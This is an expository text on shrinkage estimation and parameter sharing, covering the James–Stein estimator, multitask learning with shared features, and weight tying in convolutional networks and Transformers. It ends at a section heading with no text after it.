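The guarantee for every set of true coefficients goes back to Charles Stein, who surprised statisticians in the 1950s by proving that the plain estimates of three or more quantities are never the best choice for total squared error. Take N independent estimates with bell-curve errors of variance 1. Their expected total squared error is N. If S is the sum of the squared estimates, the estimator that Willard James and Stein published in 1961 multiplies every estimate by

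1 − (N − 2)/S

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the multiplier from the rule for a single number. If the true values scatter around zero with variance A, the best multiplier is A/(A + 1), or 1 − 1/(A + 1). A is unknown, but S tends to grow with it. When the true values follow a bell curve, (N − 2)/S averages exactly 1/(A + 1), so it can replace the unknown term. This works only because there are several similar problems. Estimating A adds little error. With N = 10 and A = 1, the expected total error is 10 for the plain estimates, 6 for James–Stein and 5 for the best multiplier.

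James and Stein proved more than this, namely that for N of at least 3 the expected total error is below N for every set of true values, wherever they come from. The proof in the chapter uses the covariance between data and fitted values, the same quantity that explains why training error understates test error. For any estimator, the expected total error equals the expected squared distance between the estimates and the data, minus N, plus twice the sum of these covariances. With bell-curve errors, each covariance is the average rate at which an estimate changes with its own data point. For the James–Stein multiplier this gives

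N − (N − 2)² E[1/S]

which is below N whenever N is at least 3. If all true values are zero, the average of 1/S is 1/(N − 2), and the total error is 2 for any such N. In ten dimensions, it is therefore 2 instead of 10. The gain falls as the true values move away from zero. A bound given by Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, puts the total error in ten dimensions at no more than 6.4 if the squared true values sum to 10, and at no more than 9.4 if they sum to 100.

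The target can also be the average of the estimates. The multiplier then applies to their deviations from the average, and if each estimate is a single number, the theorem needs at least four estimates. For M tasks with d coefficients each, the estimated weight is the one Wang and colleagues use, except that d(M − 1) − 2 replaces d(M − 1). In the ten cities with 100 sales each, Efron and Morris's bound limits the excess risk to 0.061, compared with 0.059 for the best weight. Estimating the weight therefore adds almost no risk, because 180 independent deviations are enough to estimate one number well.

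### Batting averages

Efron and Morris tested the James–Stein estimator on 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They used it to predict each player's batting average, the share of hits, over the rest of the season. The early averages ranged from 0.156 to 0.400, with a standard deviation of about 0.070. If all 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.066. Nearly all of the spread could therefore be chance, so the estimator kept only 21 per cent of each player's distance from the overall average of 0.265.

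On a scale where each early average has a noise variance of about 1, the total squared error was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates. The James–Stein estimates were closer to the later results for 15 of the 18 players. One exception was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He started at 0.400 and hit 0.346 over the rest of the season, but his James–Stein estimate was 0.290.

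One favourable sample doesn't settle how useful the method is in practice. John Tukey had suggested in 1972 that practical savings would not exceed ten per cent. Efron and Morris replied with two further examples in which the error fell by more than half. One used real data on toxoplasmosis in 36 cities of El Salvador, where sample sizes differed widely. They estimated how far each city's rate lay above or below the level expected for its age structure, and shrank the least certain estimates most. The highest estimate, 29 per cent above the expected level, came from a city with very little data and fell to 3.5 per cent. The next highest had a small standard error and fell only from 21 to 19 per cent. Likewise, when some tasks have far less data than others, their estimates should move further towards the common estimate.

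### Unrelated quantities and unusual ones

One baseball player's average might carry information about other players, but the theorem does not require the quantities to be related. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, discusses an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers towards their common mean still lowers the expected total error.

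This is possible because noise adds its own variance to the expected square of each estimate, whether or not the quantities being estimated are related. A set of estimates is therefore, on average, more spread out than the true values, and with enough estimates the analyst can tell roughly how much of the spread is noise. Stigler (1990) is not fully satisfied with the usual explanation, which assumes that the true values come from a bell curve, because Stein did not make that assumption. In Stigler's alternative, as Vassend and colleagues present it, the true values are plotted against the estimates. The plain method uses a line with slope 1, which is the right line for predicting estimates from true values. But the task is to predict true values from estimates, and the best line for that is usually flatter. Shrinkage is an attempt to approximate the flatter line.

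The gain still depends on how the quantities are related, since the reduction in error is tiny if the true values lie far apart compared with the noise. If the quantities are unrelated, the value they are shrunk towards is also arbitrary. Vassend and colleagues suppose that 40 per cent of a sample of cars are foreign and 60 per cent domestic, and that the common mean is about 27 per cent. Shrinking towards that mean lowers the estimate of the foreign share, but it would lower the estimate of the domestic share if an analyst had recorded that instead, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100 per cent. The theorem holds for either choice, since it concerns the total error over all 19 quantities and not the estimate for Chicago. Pooling coefficients has a similar problem if one city records floor area in square metres and another in square feet.

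A lower total error can therefore come with a worse estimate for one of the quantities. In the chapter's simulation of ten quantities, nine had true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one had a true value of 4. Over 1,000 simulations, the total squared error was 10.12 for the plain estimates and 8.13 for James–Stein. The estimates of the nine similar quantities all improved, but the error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, the expected James–Stein error for one of N quantities can reach about N/4 times that of its plain estimate.

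Suppose nine of the ten cities have identical coefficients and the tenth differs, again with B = 0.05 and 100 sales per city. Full pooling then gives an excess risk of about 0.026 for each of the nine cities and 0.47 for the tenth, compared with 0.20 for every city under separate fitting. The average under full pooling is 0.07, as before. Even with the best common weight of 0.78, the tenth city has an excess risk of about 0.30. The average over tasks is thus a poor guide to the risk on a particular task, and Wang and colleagues show that it can also mislead about a result computed from several tasks' predictions.

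Efron and Morris's remedy is to limit how far shrinkage may move any single estimate. In the baseball example, a limit of 0.68 standard errors lowers the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the plain estimate, and keeps 80 per cent of the reduction in total expected error. With a limit of one standard error, the forecast for Clemente becomes 0.334, much closer to the 0.346 he went on to hit, and about a tenth of the overall advantage is lost, according to the chapter.

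## What do tasks gain by sharing features while keeping their own output layers?

Pooling pulls the cities' coefficients towards each other, so it adds the most bias in a city that differs from the rest. A looser kind of sharing lets the coefficients differ by any amount and assumes only that every city's prices depend on the same few combinations of features. The agent records 20 features of each flat, but buyers might care about only two combinations of them, one for comfort and one for location. All ten cities would then share the two combinations, and each city would have its own price for each.

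Such a model has two parts. A shared representation turns the d inputs into k new features, in the same way for every task. An output layer, which belongs to a single task, turns the k features into a prediction. If both parts are linear, the true coefficients of task t are

θₜ = U wₜ

Here U is a d × k matrix, and each column defines one shared feature as a combination of the inputs. The vector wₜ holds the k output weights of task t.

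Full pooling is the case where k = 1 and every task has the same output weight. One formula per group is the case where each group has its own feature, and each task gives its own group's feature a weight of 1 and the others 0. Other output weights let tasks differ much more. Suppose one combination of features raises prices in five cities and lowers them by the same amount in the other five. The average effect is zero, so full pooling predicts no effect anywhere, but a single shared feature with output weights of 1 and −1 fits all ten cities. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) point out in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* that the tasks' parameters need not be close together in this model, as long as they lie in the same k-dimensional space.

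### Counting the parameters

The table U has dk entries and the M output layers have Mk weights, but not all of these numbers are free. Doubling a feature and halving its output weights leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does any other invertible recombination of the k features, provided that the output weights compensate. A recombination takes k² numbers, so the number of free parameters is

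dk + Mk − k² = k(d + M − k)

With d = 1,000 inputs, M = 100 tasks and k = 10 features, fitting each task separately means estimating 100,000 coefficients, while sharing features reduces that to 10,900.

The saving disappears when k = M, where the formula gives Md again. Each task can then have a feature to itself, so the shared layer does not force the tasks to share anything. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, found the same threshold for linear classifiers with two classes. They measured the size of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. With at most k tasks, the VC dimension is M(d + 1), the same as for separate classifiers. Above k tasks, it is proportional to dk + kM.

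### From parameters to prediction error

In the fixed orthonormal design, there is a simple way to see what the smaller count does to the error. Least squares with shared features amounts to two steps. Fit each task separately, which gives a table of Md estimates, each with noise variance σ²/n. Then replace this table with the closest one that has the form U wₜ. The replacement removes whatever noise does not fit the form. If the noise is small compared with the effects of the features, it can push the new table in only k(d + M − k) independent directions instead of Md. The average excess risk per task is then approximately

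σ²k(d + M − k)/(nM)

When k is much smaller than d and M, this is close to

σ²(kd/(nM) + k/n)

compared with σ²d/n for separate fitting. The term kd/(nM) is the cost of estimating the features, which all the tasks share. The term k/n is the cost of estimating an output layer, which each task has to bear alone, however many other tasks there are. With d = 1,000, k = 10, σ² = 1 and 2,000 examples per task, separate fitting has an excess risk of 0.5. Shared features give:

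| Tasks M | Coefficients to fit separately | Free parameters with shared features | Excess risk with shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 10,100 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,900 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 19,900 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 109,900 | 0.0055 |

The excess risk cannot fall below k/n = 0.005, its value for a task when the right features are already known. Error in estimating the features accounts for about nine tenths of the excess risk at 100 tasks and about a tenth at 10,000.

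The ten cities show how sharing features differs from pooling. Suppose each city has 100 sales and 20 coefficients that depend on two shared features, but the coefficients differ so much between cities that B = 1. Full pooling has an excess risk of 1.02, separate fitting 0.20 and the best partial pooling 0.17. Using two shared features lowers it to about 0.06. If the cities differ only slightly, with B = 0.05, partial pooling does about as well, at 0.059, and it doesn't require the differences to follow any pattern.

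Sharing k features adds bias if the true coefficients need more than k. Leaving out a feature increases the coefficients' total error by the feature's squared effect on them, summed over the tasks. Including it as feature k + 1 adds about σ²(d + M − 2k − 1)/n in variance. With 100 tasks in the example above, an eleventh feature must have a summed squared effect of at least 0.54, or 0.0054 per task, to reduce the error. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the data determine a weak feature's direction poorly. The threshold falls as the number of examples per task grows, so the best number of shared features rises.

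### Multitask networks and Baxter's bound

In a multitask network, all the tasks use the same hidden layer and each has its own output, a design now known as hard parameter sharing. Researchers were training such networks before there was much theory about them. Caruana reported in a conference paper that extra tasks improved generalisation by 10 to 40 per cent on road following and object recognition, and attributed the gains to five mechanisms, all of which arise because the tasks' error signals add up at the hidden layer. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) later demonstrated the idea in three domains and argued that it would work with other learning methods too.

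Sharing features can also help for reasons other than lower variance. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) lists several mechanisms, most of which go back to Caruana. One is that training on two tasks with different noise averages the noise out, which is the variance argument. Another is eavesdropping, where a feature is easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another, perhaps because the second task uses it in a more complicated way. Training on both tasks then gives the second a feature that it would have missed if trained alone. A gain of 10 to 40 per cent on a real problem can come from either mechanism, so it cannot confirm the variance argument.

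Geman and colleagues concluded that a learner's main difficulty is choosing a good preference among functions. In *Learning Model Bias* (1995), Baxter proposed learning this preference from data on many related tasks, and worked out the statistics. Baxter calls the preference "bias", which is not the statistical meaning of the word. The theory treats the tasks as random draws from an environment, such as the set of all problems of telling one handwritten character from the others. Correcting for small rotations and shifts would help with every character, so a learner can learn the correction from some characters and use it on others.

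For a network with W_R weights in the shared part and W_O weights in each output part, Baxter showed that the number of examples needed per task grows like

a + b/M

where a is proportional to W_O and b to W_R. The gain over separate learning is therefore about (W_O + W_R)/(W_O + W_R/M), which always lies between 1 and M. With 10,000 shared weights, 10 weights per output and 100 tasks, it is 91. If the output parts hold most of the weights, it is close to 1, because the tasks are then practically learning on their own.

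The gain also depends on how many parameters separate learning would have to estimate. In the linear model with d = 1,000 and k = 10, sharing features reduces the number of parameters by a factor of nine, not the 91 that follows from Baxter's comparison. That comparison includes a copy of the 10,000 shared weights for every separate task, but a separate linear task needs only 1,000 coefficients, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one.

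Baxter's fuller account, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), proves a matching lower bound for features that take only the values 0 and 1, so in that case no method could improve on the form a + b/M. Baxter also describes an experiment that used 400 Japanese characters to learn a distance between images, then used that distance unchanged to learn 2,600 new characters. Geman and colleagues had designed the distance in their digit experiment by hand, whereas this one was learned from the data of other tasks.

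### Is overfitting of shared parameters M times less likely?

Many introductions to multitask learning give a simpler version of the result. Ruder writes that the risk of overfitting the shared parameters is "an order N" smaller than the risk of overfitting the output layers, where N is the number of tasks, and credits a later paper by Baxter. That paper, *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling* (1997), bounds how much information a learner needs to learn one task alongside several others. The bound concerns the amount of data needed, not the probability of overfitting.

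The claim is roughly true for a single parameter. In the linear model with evenly spread tasks, all nM examples help estimate each shared parameter, while only n examples help estimate each output weight. One more shared parameter therefore adds about σ²/(nM) to the average task's variance, compared with σ²/n for one more weight in every output layer. But there are usually many more shared parameters. Together they add about σ²kd/(nM), while the output layer adds σ²k/n, so the shared features contribute more error whenever d exceeds M. With 1,000 inputs and 100 tasks, they contribute ten times as much. Sharing gives the features much less variance than training on one task alone, but they can still be the part of the model that overfits most.

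### Using the features on a new task

Suppose an agent who has learned features from the first ten cities opens an office in an eleventh, with only a few sales. With the features fixed, least squares has to estimate k output weights instead of d coefficients. If the features are perfect and the new task has n₀ examples, the excess risk is about σ²k/n₀. Real features contain errors from the earlier data, so we also need to know how quickly these errors disappear.

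Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, gave an answer that covers nonlinear features and many kinds of loss. For the training tasks, their bound on the excess error has three terms:

- The cost of estimating the representation. For common kinds of feature map it falls like 1/√(nM), so it disappears as the number of tasks grows, even if each has few examples.
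- The cost of estimating the task-specific predictors, which falls like 1/√n and does not benefit from more tasks.
- A small term for the chance of an unlucky sample, which shrinks with nM.

If the inputs spread evenly over d dimensions and the tasks share k features, the bound on the error from estimating the predictors is √(k/d) times the standard bound for learning each task separately. At d = 1,000 and k = 10, the ratio is one tenth. If the inputs occupy only about k dimensions, the ratio is close to 1, and Maurer and colleagues conclude that sharing isn't worth the extra computation.

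Maurer and colleagues compared their guarantee for shared features with the best that separate learning can do on noiseless two-class problems, where a flat boundary separates the classes. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, any separate method that treats all directions alike will, with 95 per cent probability, misclassify at least 28 per cent of new cases, compared with half for guessing. The guarantee is better than this limit only if n is at least several hundred times k, d is much larger than n, and there are far more than k²d tasks, which is 100,000 for the numbers used here. The proof needs these conditions, but sharing can start to help well before they are met. In their simulations, the conditions that favoured sharing matched the theory well.

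In Maurer and colleagues' bound on the error for new tasks, the term for learning the representation shrinks only as the number of tasks grows, not as each task gets more examples. They explain why with an extreme case. If every task consisted of a single point, more examples of a task would only repeat that point, so the learner would in effect have one example per task. Yet people who reuse a network often train it on a few tasks with a great many examples each, and it works.

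Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan closed this gap for linear features by adding two assumptions. The inputs must have the same distribution in every task, and the training tasks must between them use all the features. Under these assumptions every example counts. Their bound on the excess risk in the new task is of order

dk²/(nM) + k/n₀

ignoring logarithms, compared with d/n₀ for learning the new task alone. Reusing the features is therefore sure to help only if the training tasks have many more than k² times as many examples in total as the new task. For ten features, that means far more than 100 times. With fewer, the errors in the features can outweigh the saving.

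The method behind the bound weights each training input by y², the square of its outcome, then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weighted inputs are most spread out. The weighting stretches the inputs along the k feature directions because an outcome that depends on the input through those features tends to be far from zero when the input lies far out along one of them. The calculation does not use information about which task each example belongs to. It can recover the features when each task has only a handful of examples, too few to estimate the task's own coefficients, as long as there are roughly dk tasks. The proof requires normally distributed inputs because it relies on their exact fourth moments.

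No method can estimate the shared space much more accurately. Specifying a k-dimensional space inside d dimensions takes k(d − k) numbers, and Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that the squared error in the estimated space, measured by its angle to the true one, is at least of order dk/(nM). For evenly spread tasks, the upper bound they proved for their own method is larger by a factor of k.

### Why the training tasks must differ

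The lower bound also depends on the diversity of the training tasks. Suppose that all ten cities are inland and that the price of a flat near the sea depends on a combination of view and exposure to wind that has no effect elsewhere. Sales in the ten cities then contain no information about how to form that combination, however many sales there are. A model can predict prices in those cities very well with features that are useless for a port. Tripuraneni and colleagues measure diversity by ν, the average squared output weight that the training tasks put on the direction in feature space they use least. If ν is zero, no method can recover the features, and if ν is small, recovering them takes much more data.

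Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended this idea to nonlinear features and other losses. A wrong representation causes some average error on the training tasks and may cause a larger error on the worst new task. The training tasks are diverse if the worst error is never more than 1/ν times the average error, plus a small constant. Learning the features from M diverse tasks takes a total number of examples proportional to C(H) + M·C(F), where C(H) measures the complexity of the possible representations and C(F) that of the possible output layers. A new task needs a number proportional to C(F) alone. The theorem covers deep networks as the shared representation, but only if the network's exact form is known and training finds the best fit.

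An experiment in Baxter's 1995 paper shows the effect on a small scale. The inputs were the 385 strings of ten zeros and ones that contain between one and four ones, and each task was a yes-or-no rule that depended only on the number of ones. There are fourteen such rules, excluding those that give every string the same answer. After training on a single rule with 131 examples, the network made no mistakes on that rule, but its shared layer did not distinguish between strings with two, three and four ones, because the rule gave them all the same answer. With five rules and 31 examples of each, the groups of strings with different numbers of ones were well separated, though still scattered, and with 13 rules the representation was perfect.

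Learning a representation can also take fewer examples per task than training an accurate output layer on it. Aliakbarpour and colleagues study a classification problem in which k + 2 examples per task are enough to learn a good linear representation from sufficiently many tasks, provided that a perfect one exists. With k + 1 examples per task this is impossible in general, because a flat boundary in k dimensions can separate almost any k + 1 labelled points, so every representation appears to fit. With one more example, some datasets are inseparable under a wrong representation, and the method picks the representation with the smallest share of such datasets. The required number of tasks grows linearly with d but exponentially with k. Each new task still needs far more than k + 2 examples to train an accurate classifier. Aliakbarpour and colleagues see their result as a reason to add small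 datasets from many groups of people to the training data of large models, since a few examples from each group can improve the features for everyone.

### Can an efficient algorithm find the features?

The fixed-design calculation assumed that we could find the best table of the form U wₜ. This is a standard matrix problem when the design is orthonormal, but not for general inputs. The predictions depend on the product of U and the output weights, so the error is not convex, and gradient descent could in principle stop at a solution that isn't the best. Neural networks have the same problem, but they are still trained with gradient descent.

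Ding, Du and Fang (2026) proved in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* that a version of this works for linear features. Their algorithm starts with small random values for the features and output weights and takes gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Halfway through, it adds a penalty that keeps the two at a similar scale, so that errors in one disturb the other less. The number of steps grows logarithmically with the size of the problem. When there are more inputs than tasks, the average squared error in the tasks' coefficients is of order σ²dk/(nM). This matches the known lower bound apart from logarithmic factors and is k times smaller than earlier guarantees for methods that fit the data directly. Some methods based on moments or matrix decompositions had already reached this rate, but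 they depend more heavily on special properties of the data.

With Gaussian inputs, the theorem requires on the order of dk examples per task, or about 10,000 for 1,000 inputs and 10 features. With that many examples, separate fitting has an excess risk of only about 0.11σ². Sharing features across 100 tasks still cuts this roughly tenfold, but the guarantee doesn't cover tasks with fewer examples than inputs, for which separate fitting fails completely. For a new task, Ding and colleagues get an error of order dk²/(nM) + k/n₀, so the extra factor of k remains unless the new task's output weights are small.

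All these results hold the number of features fixed, so more data on earlier tasks can make the features more accurate but cannot make the output layer smaller. In practice, models trained on more data often need fewer examples to learn a new task. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, obtain this behaviour by choosing features for which even the most demanding training task needs only a simple output layer. More training data make it easier to judge how simple the output layer can be, and the error on a new task then falls faster with each new example. They say that constructing concrete families of features that satisfy their assumptions remains an open problem, so the result shows that the effect is possible in principle but does not yet explain it in real networks.

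### Approximation and estimation

Most of these theorems compare the fitted predictor with the best one in a fixed family, such as all predictors with k shared linear features, rather than splitting the error into bias and variance. Approximation error is the excess risk of that best predictor, which remains even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the additional risk from choosing a predictor with limited data. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that authors often treat the two splits as the same, although they coincide only in special cases such as ordinary least squares.

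Bias depends on the average predictor, which need not belong to the model family. Brown and Ali illustrate this with regression stumps, which predict one value below a threshold and another above it. Two stumps with different thresholds average to a function with two steps, which is no longer a stump and may be closer to the true function than any stump. In their simulation with deeper trees, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, although no tree of that depth could match the true function, because averaging over training sets cancelled the approximation error. Estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. Stopping training early or getting stuck adds an optimisation error, which Brown and Ali count under variance.

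As with stumps, the average prediction of a model with k = 1 shared feature can be one that no such model could produce. If two training sets lead to different features, the average of the two fitted tables generally needs both. We therefore can't tell from the model's bias whether one feature is enough.

Even so, the main conclusion carries over, because any bound on the average excess risk also bounds both squared bias and variance. Most of the theorems here bound the error with high probability rather than on average, so rare, very bad samples must be handled separately. If the tasks share k features, the approximation error is zero. In the fixed design with little noise, the remaining error is nearly linear in the noise, so it averages to roughly zero over training sets and nearly all of it is variance. Going from σ²d/n to σ²(kd/(nM) + k/n) is then a reduction in variance. If the tasks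 do not share k features, the approximation error appears as sharing bias.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan split the new task's error into bias and variance, but the split depends on what varies. They hold the learned features fixed and count the error from imperfect features as bias and the error from fitting the output weights as variance. This is correct for an agent who keeps the same features and only collects new sales in the eleventh city. If the sales in the first ten cities could also have turned out differently, the learned features would scatter around the true ones, and much of the error from imperfect features would count as variance.

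## What is saved by using the same weights at many places in one network?

Just as ten tasks, one per city, can share one set of feature weights, a single network can use the same weights at every place where it does a similar job, such as detecting edges in each part of a photograph. This is called weight tying. As with tasks, sharing lowers the variance of the weights but adds bias wherever the places need different ones.

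### A formula for any linear tying pattern

Wang and colleagues prove a formula that covers a large class of tying patterns. The true weights of all the places form one list, θ. Fitting each place separately gives θ plus noise, and the formula assumes that this noise has variance σ²/n in every entry and is uncorrelated between entries. Least squares meets this condition in the fixed orthonormal design if the outcomes at different places have independent noise.

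A tying pattern allows only some lists, such as those that repeat the same three numbers over and over. The pattern is linear if adding two allowed lists, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another allowed list. Let q be the number of free weights, that is, how many numbers it takes to specify an allowed list, and let θ° be the allowed list closest to θ. The tied fit is the allowed list closest to the separate estimates. Its expected squared error, added up over all places, is

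‖θ − θ°‖² + qσ²/n

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The tied fit equals θ° plus the part of the noise that lies within the set of allowed lists. The gap θ − θ° is perpendicular to that set, so the squared error of the tied fit is the squared length of the gap plus the squared length of that part of the noise, with no product term. This holds in every training set, not just on average. The noise has variance σ²/n in every direction, and the tied fit keeps it in only q of them.

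The formulas for pooling cities are special cases. With M tasks and d coefficients each, separate fitting has q = Md, full pooling has q = d, and one formula per group has q = Kd for K groups. Dividing the total error by M gives V, B + V/M and (W + KV)/M, as before. Shared features learned from the data are not a special case, because the sum of two tables with k features each can need 2k features, so the pattern is not linear. Once the features are fixed, the pattern is linear with q = Mk, which gives the usual kσ²/n per task.

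A free weight therefore adds σ²/n to the total variance whether the network uses it at one place or at a hundred. Untying a weight is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared bias by more than σ²/n. As with the groups of cities, the designer has to choose which weights to share before seeing the data.

### Three weights at 100 positions

Suppose a network cleans up a sound recording by predicting the true signal at each of 100 positions from the three measurements around it. If every position has its own weights, the network has 300 weights to learn. If the network instead slides one small set of weights, called a filter, along the whole recording, it has only three.

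With 100 recordings and a noise variance of 1, each free weight adds 0.01 to the total variance. Separate weights give a total variance of 3, or 0.03 per position, and the shared filter gives 0.03 in total, or 0.0003 per position. The shared filter has no bias if the best three weights are the same at every position. If they differ, it still has the lower error as long as their average squared distance B from the mean filter is below 0.0297. That corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 0.1 for each weight across positions, which is almost equal to the standard error of a weight estimated from one position alone.

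The same rule applies to intermediate cases. If the microphone slowly warms up, the best filter might drift steadily over the recording. Giving each weight a slope as well as an average doubles the number of free weights to six and adds 0.03 to the total variance, so it lowers the total error only if the drift accounts for more than 0.03 of the total squared bias.

The hundredfold saving requires the noise at different positions to be independent. A hum that runs through the whole recording pushes the estimates at all positions the same way, and as with correlated predictors, averaging does not remove this common error. Measurements from neighbouring positions usually share some noise, so averaging over 100 positions reduces variance less than averaging over 100 independent samples would.

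### Why convolution suits images

A convolutional network builds its layers from filters, each of which covers a small patch of the image and is applied at every position. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so with 100 inputs and 100 outputs it has 10,000 weights. Letting each output depend only on its three nearest inputs reduces this to about 300, and using the same three weights for every output reduces it to three. Convolution thus assumes that each output depends only on nearby inputs and that the same weights suit every position, and either assumption can cause bias.

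For photographs, it is nearly correct to assume that every position can be treated alike. Pointing the camera slightly further to the left would have moved every object in the picture to the right. Edges, corners and textures therefore appear almost anywhere in a large collection of photographs, and the calculation that detects an edge in one corner detects it in any other. The assumption is less accurate for images with a fixed layout. In passport photographs the eyes are always at about the same height, and in landscapes the sky is usually at the top, so a separate filter for each region may do better if there are enough images to fit it.

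Locality can matter even more than tying when the function is complicated. Suppose the outcome depends in an arbitrary way on ten inputs with four possible values each. A table of all the combinations has 4¹⁰ (about a million) entries. If the outcome is instead a sum of contributions from the eight groups of three neighbouring inputs, eight tables of 64 entries are enough. If all groups also contribute in the same way, one such table is enough. Locality therefore cuts the number of entries by a factor of about 2,000, and tying cuts it by a further factor of eight. The rapid growth in the number of examples needed as inputs are added is known as the curse of dimensionality. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, shows that very wide convolutional networks can avoid it if the target function is local, because they adapt to the function's spatial scale.

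Kumar and Deb (2026) prove a similar result for sequences of symbols in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Categorical Markov Random Fields via Discrete Diffusions*. They study diffusion models, which learn to undo random changes to training examples and can then turn random symbols into new sequences. Each sequence has ℓ symbols from a vocabulary of size S, and its probability is a product of factors that each involve at most r symbols. Without this factorization, the gap between the true and generated distributions shrinks like S^ℓ/n, where n is the number of training sequences. With it, a network with tied weights achieves S^r/n, ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows polynomially with ℓ. No method can improve the dependence on S and n by more than logarithmic factors. The proof also assumes that changing one symbol changes a sequence's probability by at most a fixed factor.

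The assumption about the factors makes the fast rate possible, and tying weights lets a network exploit it. If six symbols interact in pairs, one of the sums the network has to compute needs S³ coefficients for a vocabulary of size S, or 125,000 when S is 50. Each coefficient is a product of entries from two tables of S² numbers, so the network can store 5,000 numbers and reuse them. This tying adds no bias, because the same table entries occur in many of the sums. In simulations with 32 symbols, networks with tied weights, one of them convolutional, had fewer parameters than a fully connected network and reproduced the distribution better. For short sequences the fully connected network caught up as the training set grew, but at length 32 the gap remained.

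### Building in a symmetry

Equal treatment of positions is one example of a symmetry, a change to the input that should leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose 300 inputs arrive in 100 groups of three, and the order of the groups does not affect the outcome. In a linear model, every group must then have the same three coefficients. The coefficient lists that respect a symmetry always form a linear subspace, which includes the true list, so a fit that shares coefficients in this way has no bias and only the variance changes.

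For Gaussian inputs with equal variances and no correlation, the exact formula for least squares shows how much. The tied model is an ordinary regression on three features, each the sum of 100 inputs, so its excess risk is 3σ²/(n − 4). Without the symmetry, it is 300σ²/(n − 301). With σ² = 1 this gives:

| Examples n | 300 separate coefficients | Three tied coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no unique solution | 0.031 |
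| 400 | 3.03 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.0030 |

Sharing weights reduces variance more than a hundredfold at every n, because the untied model also has variance from directions that the random inputs happen to cover poorly.

A similar argument applies to predictors of any form, including neural networks. A fitted predictor's outputs can be averaged over all the versions of an input that the symmetry treats as equivalent, such as an image and its mirror image. If the true function has the symmetry and all versions are equally common in the data, the original predictor's expected squared error equals that of the averaged predictor plus the mean squared difference between the two. Averaging therefore never raises the expected error, and it lowers it whenever the original predictor breaks the symmetry. If the symmetry is only approximate, averaging also removes real differences between the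 versions, and the resulting bias has to be weighed against the reduction in variance.

The size of the gain depends on how many free weights remain. Mirror symmetry pairs up the pixels of an image and halves the number of coefficients in a linear model. Symmetry under all shifts forces a linear model to give every pixel the same coefficient, so the model can respond only to the total brightness. Convolutional networks avoid this by putting a nonlinear step between the filters and the sum. A filter detects edges at each position and the network adds up the detections, so the output can depend on how many edges there are without depending on where they are.

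A fully connected network cannot exploit a symmetry unless the symmetry is built into the network or its data. If its initial weights are drawn at random from a bell curve and it trains by plain gradient descent, it treats all directions in the input space alike, because rotating every input just rotates the function it learns. The limit that Maurer and colleagues used for separate learning therefore applies to it, which is an error rate of at least 28 per cent with 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions. If the class boundary had the same three coefficients for every group of inputs, a tied model would need to estimate only those three and could reduce the error to a few per cent.

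### Reuse across layers

Most language models are Transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and update these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step can bring information from other tokens into a token's list, and a feed-forward step then processes each list separately. Each layer uses the same weights for every token. A designer can also share weights across layers, but it is much less obvious that different layers need the same weights.

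Wang and colleagues apply their formula to a network in which M jobs recur at each of L layers. Each combination of job and layer has its own true weights, and V is the variance of fitting one combination separately. The squared differences between combinations split into three parts: B_job for differences between the jobs' averages, B_layer for differences between the layers' averages, and B_mix for the remainder. The table gives the excess risk for 4 jobs and 8 layers, with B_job = 0.30, B_layer = 0.06 and B_mix = 0.02.

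| Tying pattern | Excess risk | V = 0.32 | V = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights for every job and layer | V | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| One set of weights for everything | B_job + B_layer + B_mix + V/(ML) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| One set per layer, for all jobs | B_job + B_mix + V/M | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| One set per job, in all layers | B_layer + B_mix + V/L | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| One set per job plus a correction per layer | B_mix + V(M + L − 1)/(ML) | 0.13 | 0.05 |

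With little data, the best choice is one set of weights per job for the whole network. Four times as much data cuts V to 0.08. Adding a correction for each layer then helps, while keeping one set per job is slightly worse than not tying weights at all. One set for everything does badly at both data sizes because the jobs differ so much.

The calculation assumes that each layer has a true set of weights, but the layers of a real network do not. The correct final answer does not determine what the third layer should contribute, and the other layers can adapt to whatever it does. In small Transformers that Wang and colleagues trained on 64 sequences each, tied layers predicted single steps better than separate layers, but the final answers were no better than chance with either.

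### Looped networks on a fixed budget of weights

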